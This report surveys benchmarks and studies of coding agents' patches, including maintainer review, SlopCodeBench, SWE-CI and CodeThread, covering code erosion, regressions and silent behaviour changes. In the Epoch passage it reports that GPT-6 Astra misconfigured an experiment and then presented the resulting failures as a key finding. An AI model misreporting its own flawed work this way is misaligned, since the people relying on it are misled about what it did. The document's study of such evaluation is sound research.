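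The review also lacked continuous integration, a system most projects use to run tests and style checks automatically on each proposed change. It could not run on the old copies of the projects, so the researchers told maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader based on tests. In normal work, an agent could read the style check results and correct its patch before a person looked at it.

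On the other hand, the researchers removed leftover debugging files from the patches and asked maintainers to ignore missing tests. Ignoring missing tests is especially lenient for legacy code, where Feathers advises writing tests before changing anything. If a system has few tests and a patch adds none, the next developer faces the same problem. The study provides no way to tell whether the conditions that helped the agents outweighed those that hurt them.

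The changes were also small, with the human patches in the sample averaging about 17 lines. In an earlier comparison, METR's staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks for which the human patches averaged more than 500 lines. A larger change gives a reviewer more to object to, and an old system may have nobody left who can review changes as well as these maintainers could. The 24-point gap comes from small fixes in three well-kept Python projects, so the gap for legacy code could be quite different.

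### Newer models and work that is hard to score

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, was released in September 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Most evidence on how people judge newer models comes from other kinds of work.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave six models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results against the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. At 65%, someone still has to find and fix the mistakes, and Epoch would reject or revise the same work from a person.

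Some of those mistakes would be hard for an automatic check to catch. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs could not produce an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The experiment ran and produced data, and only someone who understood its purpose would see that the conclusion was wrong. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks, including coding, than on open-ended ones.

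A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested newer models and found that none of six met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of many benchmarks.

Every model fell short partly because Epoch drops tasks once models can do them, and models will keep falling short as long as it chooses tasks this way. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task, for example, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step.

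METR's recent work shows a similar contrast between tasks that a program can score and tasks that need judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on abilities that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original plot showed that the length of task leading models could complete was doubling every four months. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities are still improving exponentially.

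The update also includes tasks that are hard to score. Newsroom America reports that in one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can meet a minimum standard without being one METR would want to use.

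METR (2026) had noticed something similar when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before its June release. The model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. But on an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize.

None of these results is a merge rate, so they do not show how large the gap between tests and maintainers would be for the models of late 2026. They also compare performance on different tasks. For example, Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks, but the original tasks are both easier to complete and simpler to check. The maintainer study avoids this problem because its test results and maintainer reviews cover the same patches.

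## SlopCodeBench and SWE-CI: benchmarks in which code must be extended

The maintainers in METR's study read each patch once. They could object that a patch would be hard to build on, but nobody then built on it. In two benchmarks from 2026, an agent changes a program, then receives a new request and has to start from the code it wrote for the last one. If it made a poor design decision early on, it has to work around that decision or undo it.

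SlopCodeBench (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) starts the agent in an empty folder and gives it requests written by hand. SWE-CI starts with an existing project and derives its requests from the tests that the project had months later.

### A search tool built in five checkpoints

SlopCodeBench has 36 problems, divided into 196 steps called checkpoints. At each problem's first checkpoint, the agent writes a program from scratch. At each later one, it receives a new specification and its own code, but no record of the earlier conversation. It therefore has to read the code to work out how the program works.

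One problem asks for a tool that searches source code. The user supplies a folder and a file of search rules, and the tool prints one line for each match. The requirements grow as follows:

1. The tool searches Python files for exact text or for regular expressions, which describe patterns of characters.
2. It also searches JavaScript and C++ files, and a rule can apply to some languages only.
3. Rules can describe the structure of code. In these rules `$X` stands for any single element of code and has to match the same text each time, so `$X == $X` finds `a == a` but not `a == b`.
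4. Rules can also select parts of the code by other criteria and fix what they find.
5. The tool supports Go, Rust and Java as well.

If an agent's first version assumes Python throughout the code, the agent has to revise code in many places at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth. If it keeps the language-specific code in one place, it can add a language there without changing the rest. The third checkpoint tests a different decision. Its new rules require the tool to parse each file into its grammatical parts, but a regular expression treats a program as a string of characters. A tool designed entirely around regular expressions therefore needs a new core.

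The specification covers only what the user types and what the tool prints. It doesn't name files, functions or data structures, because that would give away part of the design, so the agent chooses them. The tests run the finished program from outside, so they work with any internal structure, and a working solution can't fail because of a function's name, as it could in the pylint task. The agent never sees the tests or learns whether it passed.

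Orlanski and colleagues report three pass rates for checkpoints:

- The core rate requires only the tests of behaviour that the specification states or shows.
- The isolated rate requires every test written for the current checkpoint, including unusual inputs and error handling.
- The strict rate also requires every test from earlier checkpoints.

GPT-5.5 had the highest strict rate of the 15 models in the paper, 14.8% (29 of 196 checkpoints). Its isolated rate was 28.1% and its core rate was 66.8%. No model passed every checkpoint of any problem.

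The strict rate is low partly because an agent that overlooks one unusual input at the first checkpoint and never fixes the mistake also fails every later checkpoint. Agents also have to infer some of these cases from the specification. A second author reviewed each problem, and the team refined ambiguous tests after trial runs with an agent. But OpenAI's audits found many hidden tests that required something nobody could reasonably infer, and SlopCodeBench has not had an outside review on that scale. The gap between 14.8% and 66.8% therefore reflects both careless programming and failures to guess what the tests require.

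### Structural erosion and verbosity

Orlanski and colleagues also calculate two measures from the code itself, without running it.

Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complex functions. It builds on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. This is usually one more than the number of decisions in it, so a function without any branches has a complexity of 1, and a single "if" raises it to 2. Each function receives a mass:

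mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

The square root makes length count for less than complexity. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 20 and two 25-line functions with a complexity of 5 each. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200, and the small ones have 5 × 5 = 25 each. Only the large one is above the cutoff, so erosion is 200/250 = 0.8.

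An agent could reduce erosion to zero by splitting the large function into four pieces with complexities of 5 or 6. This helps the next developer if each piece does one recognizable job, but the score is the same if the agent cuts the function at arbitrary points, which may make the code harder to follow than before.

Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code in the program or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as a variable that the program uses only once. A line that does both counts once. In the invoice example, the copied routine would raise verbosity because most of its lines duplicate the original.

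### How the agents' code changed

Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. Between the first and last checkpoints, the average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. Nearly all the growth in verbosity came from duplicated code, while the density of wasteful patterns barely changed.

One of the clearest cases is the problem forge, a command-line tool for managing computing resources. Over eight checkpoints, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded the program's main function from 38 lines to 240, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92, so its mass rose from about 80 to about 1,425. At first the function used Python's standard library to read the user's options. By the end, the agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which had two almost identical branches for each of seven options. Adding another option in the same way would require two more branches.

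To see whether this is normal, Orlanski and colleagues calculated the same measures for 473 Python projects on GitHub. They sampled up to 30 commits (saved sets of changes) from each project's history.

| Measure | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
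| Share of histories in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The difference in average erosion is hard to explain away. It hardly depends on how popular the human projects are, and even SciPy, a scientific library at the high end of the human range, scores only 0.44. The verbosity comparison is less fair, because the researchers based many of the wasteful patterns on the habits of AI models and may have missed wasteful habits more common among people. High verbosity can also result from how a project organizes its code. Hugging Face's Transformers library scores 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models.

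The rates of decline are the weakest part of the comparison. An agent's step adds a whole feature to a small, young program, whereas a human step runs from one randomly chosen commit to the next and can cover any amount of work on a much larger program. The finding that erosion grows five times faster in agents' code depends on treating these steps as equivalent.

### Prompts that ask for better code

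The researchers then tried two other prompts on three GPT models. In one, they told the agent to avoid faults such as oversized functions, long chains of "if" statements and single-use variables. In the other, they told it to plan before writing code and tidy up afterwards.

With the first prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the prompt lists some of the faults that the measures count. But the code generally still got worse from one checkpoint to the next, by an average of 1.3 percentage points. Only GPT-5.4 with the first prompt ended with better code than it started with. A team that adds such instructions would therefore start with cleaner code but would probably still have to clean it up later.

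The instructions also lowered GPT-5.5's strict rate from 14.8% to 9.2%, a loss of 11 checkpoints. GPT-5.4 lost three checkpoints and GPT-5.3 Codex lost none. Across models, the two prompts raised the cost of a checkpoint by about 12%.

### Scores of newer models

Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, hosts a leaderboard with newer results. By November 2026, its *SlopCode Bench* page listed a strict rate of 16.3% for GPT-6 Astra, above GPT-5.5's 14.8%. The best isolated rate had risen from 28.1% to 32.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol), and the best core rate from about 67% to 74% (Claude Opus 5.5).

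The new strict record is 32 checkpoints, three more than before. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) puts SlopCodeBench's margin of error at 15.5 points either way, because it has only 36 separate problems. Even if all 196 checkpoints were independent, the margin at this level would be about five points, so a lead of three checkpoints (1.5 points) could easily be luck. The core rate's gain of 13 checkpoints is somewhat better evidence of progress.

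Verbosity has improved much more. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.158 at its highest listed effort setting, below the average of 0.19 for human projects, so it is no longer true that every leading model writes more verbose code than people. These results should be read with caution because Snorkel now lists 205 kinds of wasteful pattern instead of 137, and it mixes runs that used different prompts without labelling them.

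The finding about erosion still holds. Claude Fable 5.1 had an erosion score of 0.467, GPT-6 Astra 0.559 and GPT-6 Sol at least 0.754, all well above the human average of 0.34. More computation reduces erosion but does not reliably improve correctness. Raising Claude Opus 5.5 from medium to extra-high effort cut its erosion from 0.700 to 0.495, but its strict rate fell from 14.3% to 12.8% and its cost per checkpoint rose from $0.99 to $4.17.

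### SWE-CI's loop of requirements and code

The "CI" in SWE-CI stands for continuous integration. Chen and colleagues searched GitHub for Python projects with unit tests, at least three years of maintenance and more than 500 stars. From 68 of these projects they took 100 pairs of versions. The versions in a pair are on average 233 days and 71 commits apart, and at least 500 lines of source code changed between them in each pair.

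The agent starts with the earlier version and has to make it pass the tests of the later one. The work proceeds in rounds, with two agents that normally run on the same model:

1. An agent called the Architect examines the tests that still fail, traces the failures to the source code and writes up to five requirements. It describes the behaviour it wants and leaves the implementation open.
2. An agent called the Programmer reads the requirements and changes the code.
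3. The benchmark's software runs the tests and returns the remaining failures to the Architect.

The loop ends when all the tests pass or after 20 rounds. The agents work towards the later version in their own way rather than repeating the 71 human commits, so the 233 days measure the time between the two versions, not how long the agents' own work spans.

### Normalized change and EvoScore

After each round, SWE-CI counts how many of the later version's tests the code passes. It then converts this count, n, into a score called the normalized change. If n₀ is the number that the original code passed and n* the number that the developers' later version passes, the score is

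(n − n₀) / (n* − n₀) if n is at least n₀

(n − n₀) / n₀ if n is below n₀

If the original code passes 80 tests and the developers' later version passes 100, an agent whose code passes 90 has closed half the gap and scores 0.5. An agent whose code passes only 60 has lost a quarter of the original 80 and scores −0.25. A score of 1 means the agent has closed the whole gap, and −1 means its code passes no tests.

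The count is a net figure, so an agent that makes 15 new tests pass and breaks 5 old ones ends with 90, the same as an agent that makes 10 pass and breaks none. A maintainer would prefer the second result, since users may depend on the behaviours the first agent broke. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) criticizes simple pass rates for this reason and argues that evaluators should measure new features and preserved behaviour separately.

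EvoScore combines the rounds into one number. It is a weighted average of the normalized changes a₁, a₂ and so on:

EvoScore = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺa_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)

With γ = 1, this is the ordinary average. A larger γ gives later rounds more weight. With γ = 2, each round counts twice as much as the one before.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | EvoScore, γ = 1 | EvoScore, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
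| Early lead, then decline | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Slow start, then progress | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

The first agent scores (2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.4) / 14 = 6.4/14, or about 0.46, and the second scores 8.2/14, or about 0.59. Chen and colleagues want later rounds to count more because a quick fix that makes the next change difficult should lower the agent's score. When they raised γ, models from MiniMax, OpenAI and DeepSeek fell in the ranking, while those from Kimi, GLM and Qwen rose.

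The first agent's decline is a warning, since its code passes fewer tests after each round. The second agent's rise is harder to interpret. The agent may have built a sound structure first, or it may just have been slow to finish work that was always possible. As γ increases, EvoScore depends more on the last round alone, and so approaches a measure of whether the agent finished the task. Most models fully solved fewer than half of the tasks. A task may go unfinished because the code is poor, but also because a requirement is hard or the Architect misread the tests.

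### Regressions, style and the maintainability index

SWE-CI's zero-regression rate is the share of tasks in which an agent breaks no passing test in any round. Only two Claude Opus models exceeded 0.5. Most of the 20 models scored below 0.25, which means they broke something in more than three quarters of tasks, even if they repaired it later. This is probably the benchmark's most useful result for anyone maintaining an old system, because the same models do well when they fix one bug at a time.

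Chen and colleagues also suggest that regressions become more frequent but smaller as the work goes on. The evidence is weak. Regressions became more frequent for 12 of the 20 models and smaller for 11, which is close to what we would expect with no trend.

The models in these results predate the leading ones of late 2026. In BOBA-Bench, the closest newer evidence, Cuadron and Gupta gave agents chains of 20 requests based on the histories of 140 Python projects. Claude Opus 5.5 broke a passing test in 23% of its attempts at a chain, and none of the ten models did so in more than 43%. SWE-CI and BOBA-Bench use different tasks and tests, so their figures are not directly comparable, but the newer results suggest that SWE-CI's rates understate what current models can do.

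For the tasks that agents solved, Chen and colleagues compared the agents' code with the developers' on two automatic measures. The first was pylint's score for conventions such as line length and naming. On this score, 15 of the 20 models did better than the developers. The second was the maintainability index, which combines several properties of code into one number. A common version is

171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 C − 16.2 ln L

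where C is cyclomatic complexity, L is the number of lines and V is a measure of size based on the symbols in the code. A higher number is meant to indicate code that is easier to maintain. All 20 models did worse than the developers on this index.

The split makes sense because a model can follow a naming rule one line at a time, while keeping complexity down requires decisions about the whole program. A team therefore can't rely on a clean style report as evidence that an agent's code is easy to maintain.

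But the index is a crude measure. In the version above, doubling the number of lines lowers the index by about 11 points, while adding one decision lowers it by 0.23. Orlanski and colleagues chose not to use it in SlopCodeBench because a single combined score cannot distinguish duplicated code from concentrated complexity.

The agents also changed fewer lines than the developers did. Chen and colleagues conclude that the developers' extra lines were an investment in better structure. Some probably were, but the developers were also doing several months of ordinary work on their projects. They may have changed many things that no test checks, so the agents had no reason to touch them.

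### Tests and starting points

SWE-CI measures maintainability with tests and derives its requirements from them, so untested behaviour doesn't affect the score. In the invoice example, the Architect would not ask the Programmer to preserve the rounding, and a Programmer that "corrected" it would lose no points. SWE-CI also selects popular, well-tested projects, where untested behaviour matters least. The Programmer can read the tests before writing code, though it can't run them, so it can write code to satisfy a particular test. SlopCodeBench prevents this by hiding its tests.

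SlopCodeBench contains no old system. The agent writes every line itself, within at most eight checkpoints, from written specifications that describe everything the program is supposed to do. Feathers's advice to treat current behaviour as correct does not apply, because nobody depends on undocumented behaviour and the tests enforce only what the specifications require or imply. Orlanski and colleagues deliberately started the agent with an empty folder, reasoning that an agent working in a mature project benefits from design decisions that people have already made. This is a good reason if the aim is to study an agent's own designs, but it means that the benchmark gives little information about how an agent handles designs made by others.

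*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that hand-written stages do not follow how features grow in real projects. Its benchmark takes 73 features in four programming languages from project histories, and the agent again continues from its own code. Agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time, but the finished feature worked in only 28.5% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing 49.3% of the features. The decline over repeated edits is therefore not limited to Python or to invented requirements.

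### Poor design or uncorrected mistakes

These declines don't prove that the agents' designs were bad. In SlopCodeBench, the core pass rate fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last, but later checkpoints may simply be harder. An agent may also be building on a mistake it never noticed, which can happen in well-structured code too. Separating these explanations requires giving an agent the same later task twice, once with its own earlier code and once with code known to be sound.

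In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this experiment on 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. For the second and third changes, each agent started once from the developers' code and once from its own. Across 1,996 such pairs, agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code. When the tests for earlier changes also had to pass, the difference was 14.0 points.

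In about two-thirds of the pairs, the agent's own code already failed some of those earlier tests before the new task began. In the pairs where it passed them all, the disadvantage disappeared, and agents did 2.7 points better with their own code (plausible range: 0.5 points worse to 6.1 points better). Most of the decline therefore came from mistakes the agents had left in the code rather than from awkward structure.

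Agents rarely find such mistakes later. Wang and colleagues found that in about 95% of the stages that followed a failed stage, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Agents met a stage's new requirements in 22.6% of cases after a failed stage, compared with 70.2% after a successful one. Part of that difference must come from hard features in which every stage is likely to fail, but Cuadron and Gupta found the same pattern in longer chains. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded at 96.5% of requests that built on no failed requests, and at 78.1% of those that built on three or more.

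These results weaken the premise, shared by SlopCodeBench and SWE-CI, that falling test scores reveal poor design. SlopCodeBench's own data also weaken it, because a program's erosion was almost unrelated to whether the agent passed the next checkpoint (correlation of −0.018).

These results do not rule out harm that takes longer to appear. Pan and colleagues used small changes, typically 17 lines, and at most two came before the task they measured. The cases in which agents' code passed all the earlier tests were also the easier ones, where structure may matter less. The next developer in these experiments was always another agent, which, unlike a person, does not get tired reading 240 lines of nested branches.

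## CodeThread: building on agent code compared with human code

Agent code that passes its tests might still be harder to build on than human code. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, June 2026) tested this with CodeThread, a method for turning ordinary benchmark tasks into two-step ones. Agents succeeded less often when they built on agent code than when they built on human code, although both versions had passed the same tests.

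### Two versions of the same functions

Each CodeThread task comes from an existing benchmark, which supplies a codebase, an issue and tests. The method has four steps:

1. The researchers delete the bodies of a few functions and keep the lines that give each function's name and inputs.
2. A language model reads the original functions and describes what they do. An agent writes new bodies from this description.
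3. The researchers run the benchmark's tests on the result. They keep it only if it passes the tests of existing behaviour and still fails all the tests for the issue.
4. An agent running on the same model tackles the issue twice, once with the human functions and once with the agent's.

The model, the issue and the final tests stay the same, so a lower success rate with the agent's functions means they are harder to build on than the human code, a problem the first round of tests did not detect.

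Step 3 removes some of the agents' worst code and some of their best. If the issue describes a bug in the human functions, an agent may happen to write those functions without the bug, which leaves nothing to fix in step 4. On SWE-bench Verified, 186 to 233 of the 441 suitable tasks remained, depending on the model. The results therefore apply only to agent code that gets the same test results as the human version.

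### Results by benchmark and task type

Patel and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, GLM 4.7 and MiniMax M2.5. Besides SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, they used SWE-Bench Multilingual, which has bug fixes in several languages, and FeatBench, where the task is to add new features. The table gives the change in resolve rate, in percentage points, when the agent started from agent code instead of human code. It covers only tasks that remained after step 3 for all four models. The paper gives the task count for FeatBench, and the other three counts follow from the paper's percentages.

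| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 99 | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 32 | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 259 | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | 16 | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse building on agent code than on human code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, by up to 13.1 points. The exceptions were small, with GPT-5 gaining one task on Multilingual and two on SWE-Bench Pro, and Claude gaining one on FeatBench. Each FeatBench task is worth 6.25 points, so GPT-5's loss there was two tasks.

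Across all 406 tasks, GPT-5 resolved 187 whether it started from human or agent code. Claude fell from 216 to 191, MiniMax from 217 to 192 and GLM from 212 to 173. The average drop across the four models is 5.5 percentage points, almost the same as the 5.6 that Pan and colleagues found.

By task type, the average drop was largest for refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does:

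- refactoring: 8.2 points
- features combined with refactoring: 6.8 points
- new features: 6.3 points
- bug fixes: 4.1 points

Part of this difference comes from the benchmarks. All the refactoring tasks are from SWE-Bench Pro, while most of the bug fixes are from the two benchmarks with smaller changes. On SWE-Bench Pro alone, the drop for bug fixes is 5.4 points. GPT-5 did slightly better at refactoring with agent code, by two tasks out of 70.

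CodeThread ran each condition once, and an agent that tries the same task twice can succeed once and fail once by luck. Individual figures in the table are therefore unreliable. For example, Claude's drop of 5.1 points on SWE-bench Verified shrinks to 1.4 when all 215 of its surviving tasks are counted. The overall result is more reliable. In the full data, 454 pairs of runs had different outcomes, and the run that built on human code succeeded in 64.3% of them, or about 292 to 162. If the starting code made no difference, luck would almost never produce a split this uneven.

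### What predicted failure on agent code

To find out what separated the two groups, Patel and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the 405 pairs with complete data. It estimates how each feature changes the odds that the agent succeeded only with the human code, when the other features stay the same. An odds ratio of 1 means a feature makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it doubles the odds.

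| Feature | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's functions have higher cyclomatic complexity | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| Agent's functions have higher cognitive complexity, which penalizes nesting | 1.00 | 0.67–1.48 |
| Agent's functions have higher Halstead volume, a measure of size | 1.03 | 0.69–1.53 |
| Agent's functions have more lines | 0.92 | 0.53–1.61 |
| Agent's functions change input validation or error handling | 1.83 | 1.15–2.92 |
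| Follow-on change adds more lines when built on agent code | 1.88 | 1.02–3.46 |
| Other models usually solve the task | 1.42 | 1.12–1.78 |

If the human code wins 60% of pairs without a change to validation or error handling, its odds are 1.5 to 1. Multiplying by 1.83 gives about 2.75 to 1, so the human code would win about 73% of pairs with such a change. The extra lines in the follow-on change are harder to interpret, because an agent may write more code when it is already struggling.

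None of the four complexity and size measures of the agent's functions predicted the outcome, and the regression as a whole explains only a small part of the variation in outcomes. But the intervals for the four measures are wide, partly because the measures are correlated. CodeThread also gives agents little opportunity to design anything badly, because they fill in a few functions whose names and inputs people have already chosen and never decide how to divide up a program. The study is therefore a weak test of whether structure matters.

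### Silent changes in behaviour

An LLM judge, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, identified the changes to validation and error handling by comparing the agent's functions with the human ones. A person checked 50 of its labels and agreed with 48 on whether such a change had occurred, but saw the judge's answers first. With a second judge, Kimi K2.6, the odds ratio was similar, at 1.70.

The agents' changes are of three kinds: adding or removing a check that stops the function for some inputs, substituting a default for a missing or invalid value, and handling errors differently. In one TypeScript project, an agent restored a menu option with an extra condition that could disable it, so clicking it no longer opened a dialog box. No existing test covered this. When the follow-on issue called for another option, the agent copied the condition into it, and all nine new tests failed. In a C program, the human-written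 function reported failure to the code that had called it, but the agent's version looked for certain words in the error message and, if it found them, printed the message and continued.

Such changes usually stayed in the code, but they did not explain most failures. The judge examined 262 pairs in which the human code won and the agent's functions differed in more than style. It traced the failing test to the difference in 54 pairs (20.6%). This share may understate the effect, because many of the human code's wins were due to chance. If chance accounts for about as many wins on each side, roughly 130 of the human code's 292 wins reflect a real disadvantage of building on agent code, and 54 would be about two-fifths of those.

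Some of the changes may also come from the instructions rather than the agents. Patel and colleagues print the description for one function in Astropy, an astronomy library. It includes an instruction to raise an error if two inputs have incompatible shapes, but its outline of the function's steps has no such check. An agent that followed that instruction could add a check that the original function never had.

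Suppose an agent has to restore the routine in the invoice example from a description that doesn't mention the rounding. It would probably round once instead of rounding every line, and the existing tests would still pass. The follow-on task is to add the charity discount, with a test for three items at $9.99. The old routine gives $2.01 in tax and the agent's gives $2.02, so the test fails even if the agent adds the discount correctly. Complexity metrics wouldn't reveal the problem, since rounding once takes no more code. A closer match to the three kinds of change would be a routine that doesn't issue an invoice when a price is missing. If the agent's version treated a missing price as zero, the company would charge nothing for that item.

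Broadly similar differences are common in patches that pass. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) generated new tests to compare agents' passing patches with the developers' own. On average, 29.6% of the agents' patches behaved differently, and running all the developers' tests missed 82.7% of those. A difference is not always a mistake, since two correct patches can treat an unspecified input differently (*Patch correctness in automated program repair*, 2026). For legacy code, though, Feathers's advice requires a change to be shown to be acceptable.

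### Why the two experiments disagree

Pan and colleagues found no clear disadvantage in agent code that passed all the earlier tests, while CodeThread found one in code selected for passing. The results differ less than they seem to, because Pan and colleagues did measure a 1.4-point drop for such code on the new task alone, with a plausible range from a 4.0-point drop to a 1.1-point gain. Their tasks also overlapped less than CodeThread's, with 55 of the 200 later tasks unrelated to the earlier changes.

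CodeThread may also overstate the disadvantage of building on agent code. If a test requires an unstated detail of the kind OpenAI's audits found, an agent might be able to infer it from the human functions but not from the agent-written ones. Models may also have memorized the human fix, which fits the human functions best. Pan and colleagues acknowledge the memorization problem in their own data, but two outside reviewers had checked that their tests matched the instructions.

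One CodeThread case shows how hard it is to separate poor code from a bad fit with later code. An agent had to make a scheduling tool work with Python 3. The developers defined two missing names once for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines that the task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next. When the benchmark then added later code from the project's history, which relied on the shared names, the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests. The developers' fix was more general, but the people who wrote the later code also knew those names existed.

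### Needle in the Repo

CodeThread detects a poor design only if a later task fails. *Needle in the Repo* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) inspects the design directly. Its benchmark consists of 21 small C++ projects written for the purpose, each focused on one design quality, such as reusing existing code or limiting dependencies between components. Each project has hidden functional tests and a hidden structural check, a program that searches the submitted code for signs of a poor design.

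CodeThread tested 23 set-ups of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen models on every project, which gave 483 outcomes. Of these, 239 passed the functional tests, but 64 of those failed the structural check. That is 13.3% of all outcomes, and 27% of those an ordinary benchmark would count as successes. Three projects account for 48 of the 64 failures.

In one of the three, the agent extends a function called `add` in stages until it handles four types of number. Seventeen set-ups wrote a separate copy for each type. Their code passed all the functional tests but failed the structural check, which requires one generic function because separate copies would mean writing another for every further type. This failure is debatable. Each copy is a single line, and C++ does not allow `add` to be called on two pieces of text unless one of the copies accepts text. The generic version does accept text, since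 C++ joins text with the same plus sign. The approved design therefore loosens the function's input rules, and changes to input rules were among the better predictors of failure in CodeThread.

Another project tests whether agents restructure and reuse existing code, like the invoice example with its copied routine. Sixteen set-ups passed the functional tests but failed the structural check, and none passed both. Every set-up failed the same five of the 21 projects. Zhu and colleagues tested their checks on good solutions, shortcuts and near misses, but a check that every model fails may still be too narrow.

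### The dispute over static metrics

A structural failure matters if it makes later work slower, more expensive or more prone to error. Researchers have long disagreed about whether static metrics, which measure code without running it, predict these effects.

Much of the case against these metrics concerns code size. Longer code tends to have more faults and higher complexity, so a metric can look useful merely because it tracks length. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) cites work by El Emam and colleagues in which most of a widely used set of metrics were no longer associated with faults after the researchers controlled for size. *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022) describes other studies that found the same for maintenance. More recently, Pan and colleagues tested six properties of agents' earlier changes, including size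 and complexity, and none predicted when a change would hinder the next task. They had only 36 such cases, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

On the other side, *Evidence is All We Need* (2024) cites research suggesting that complexity can predict maintenance problems in single functions, even if it fails for whole files. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) tested CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when code has faults such as deep nesting. They asked models to refactor 5,000 Python programs of 60 to 120 lines, a range narrow enough to limit the effect of size. All five mid-sized models broke the tests less often on healthier code. The best, Qwen3-Coder, broke 19% of programs scoring at least 9 and 28% of the rest. Claude Code broke about 5% in both groups, with no significant difference. Some of the researchers work at CodeScene,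 which owns the metric, and the programs were competition entries that nobody had to maintain.

A stronger agent may cope with poor structure in small programs but still struggle with the worst old code. In *From Cosmetic to Structural* (2026), agents that received CodeHealth guidance refactored healthy code successfully far more often than agents with a basic prompt. For Python code with a CodeHealth score of 5, the guided agents' success rate was 25 points lower because their bolder changes broke more behaviour, though the study had few programs with such low scores. Poor structure can also cost money without causing a failure. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that the CodeHealth score predicted how much text a model had to process to review a change.

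These findings are compatible with CodeThread's. A metric may distinguish tidy files from tangled ones and still be of little use for comparing two versions of the same short function. The checks in *Needle in the Repo* are also more specific than a complexity score, since each predicts that a particular kind of later change will be difficult. Zhu and colleagues did not test those predictions by requesting the change. For `add`, an agent could support a fifth type by writing one more line, so the extra work would probably be small. For the copied invoice routine, a new tax rate would be a more serious test, because an agent that updated only one copy would leave the report wrong. Until someone runs such tests, a failed structural check is a reason to look at the code, but only weak evidence that the next change will fail.

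### Longer histories and human developers

CodeThread stops after two steps, so it cannot show whether small harms add up over years. Its models are also out of date, and older than those Pan and colleagues tested, such as GPT-5.6 Luna.

In *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), people rather than agents did the follow-on work. The experiment had 151 participants, nearly all professional developers. One group added a feature to a Java web application, with or without an AI assistant. New developers then extended that code without AI. The researchers found no significant difference between those who extended AI-assisted code and those who extended unassisted code, either in how long they took or in the quality of the code they wrote. But the experiment took place in late 2024, when a person still directed the assistant closely, so it provides little evidence about code that an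 agent wrote alone and nobody read carefully.

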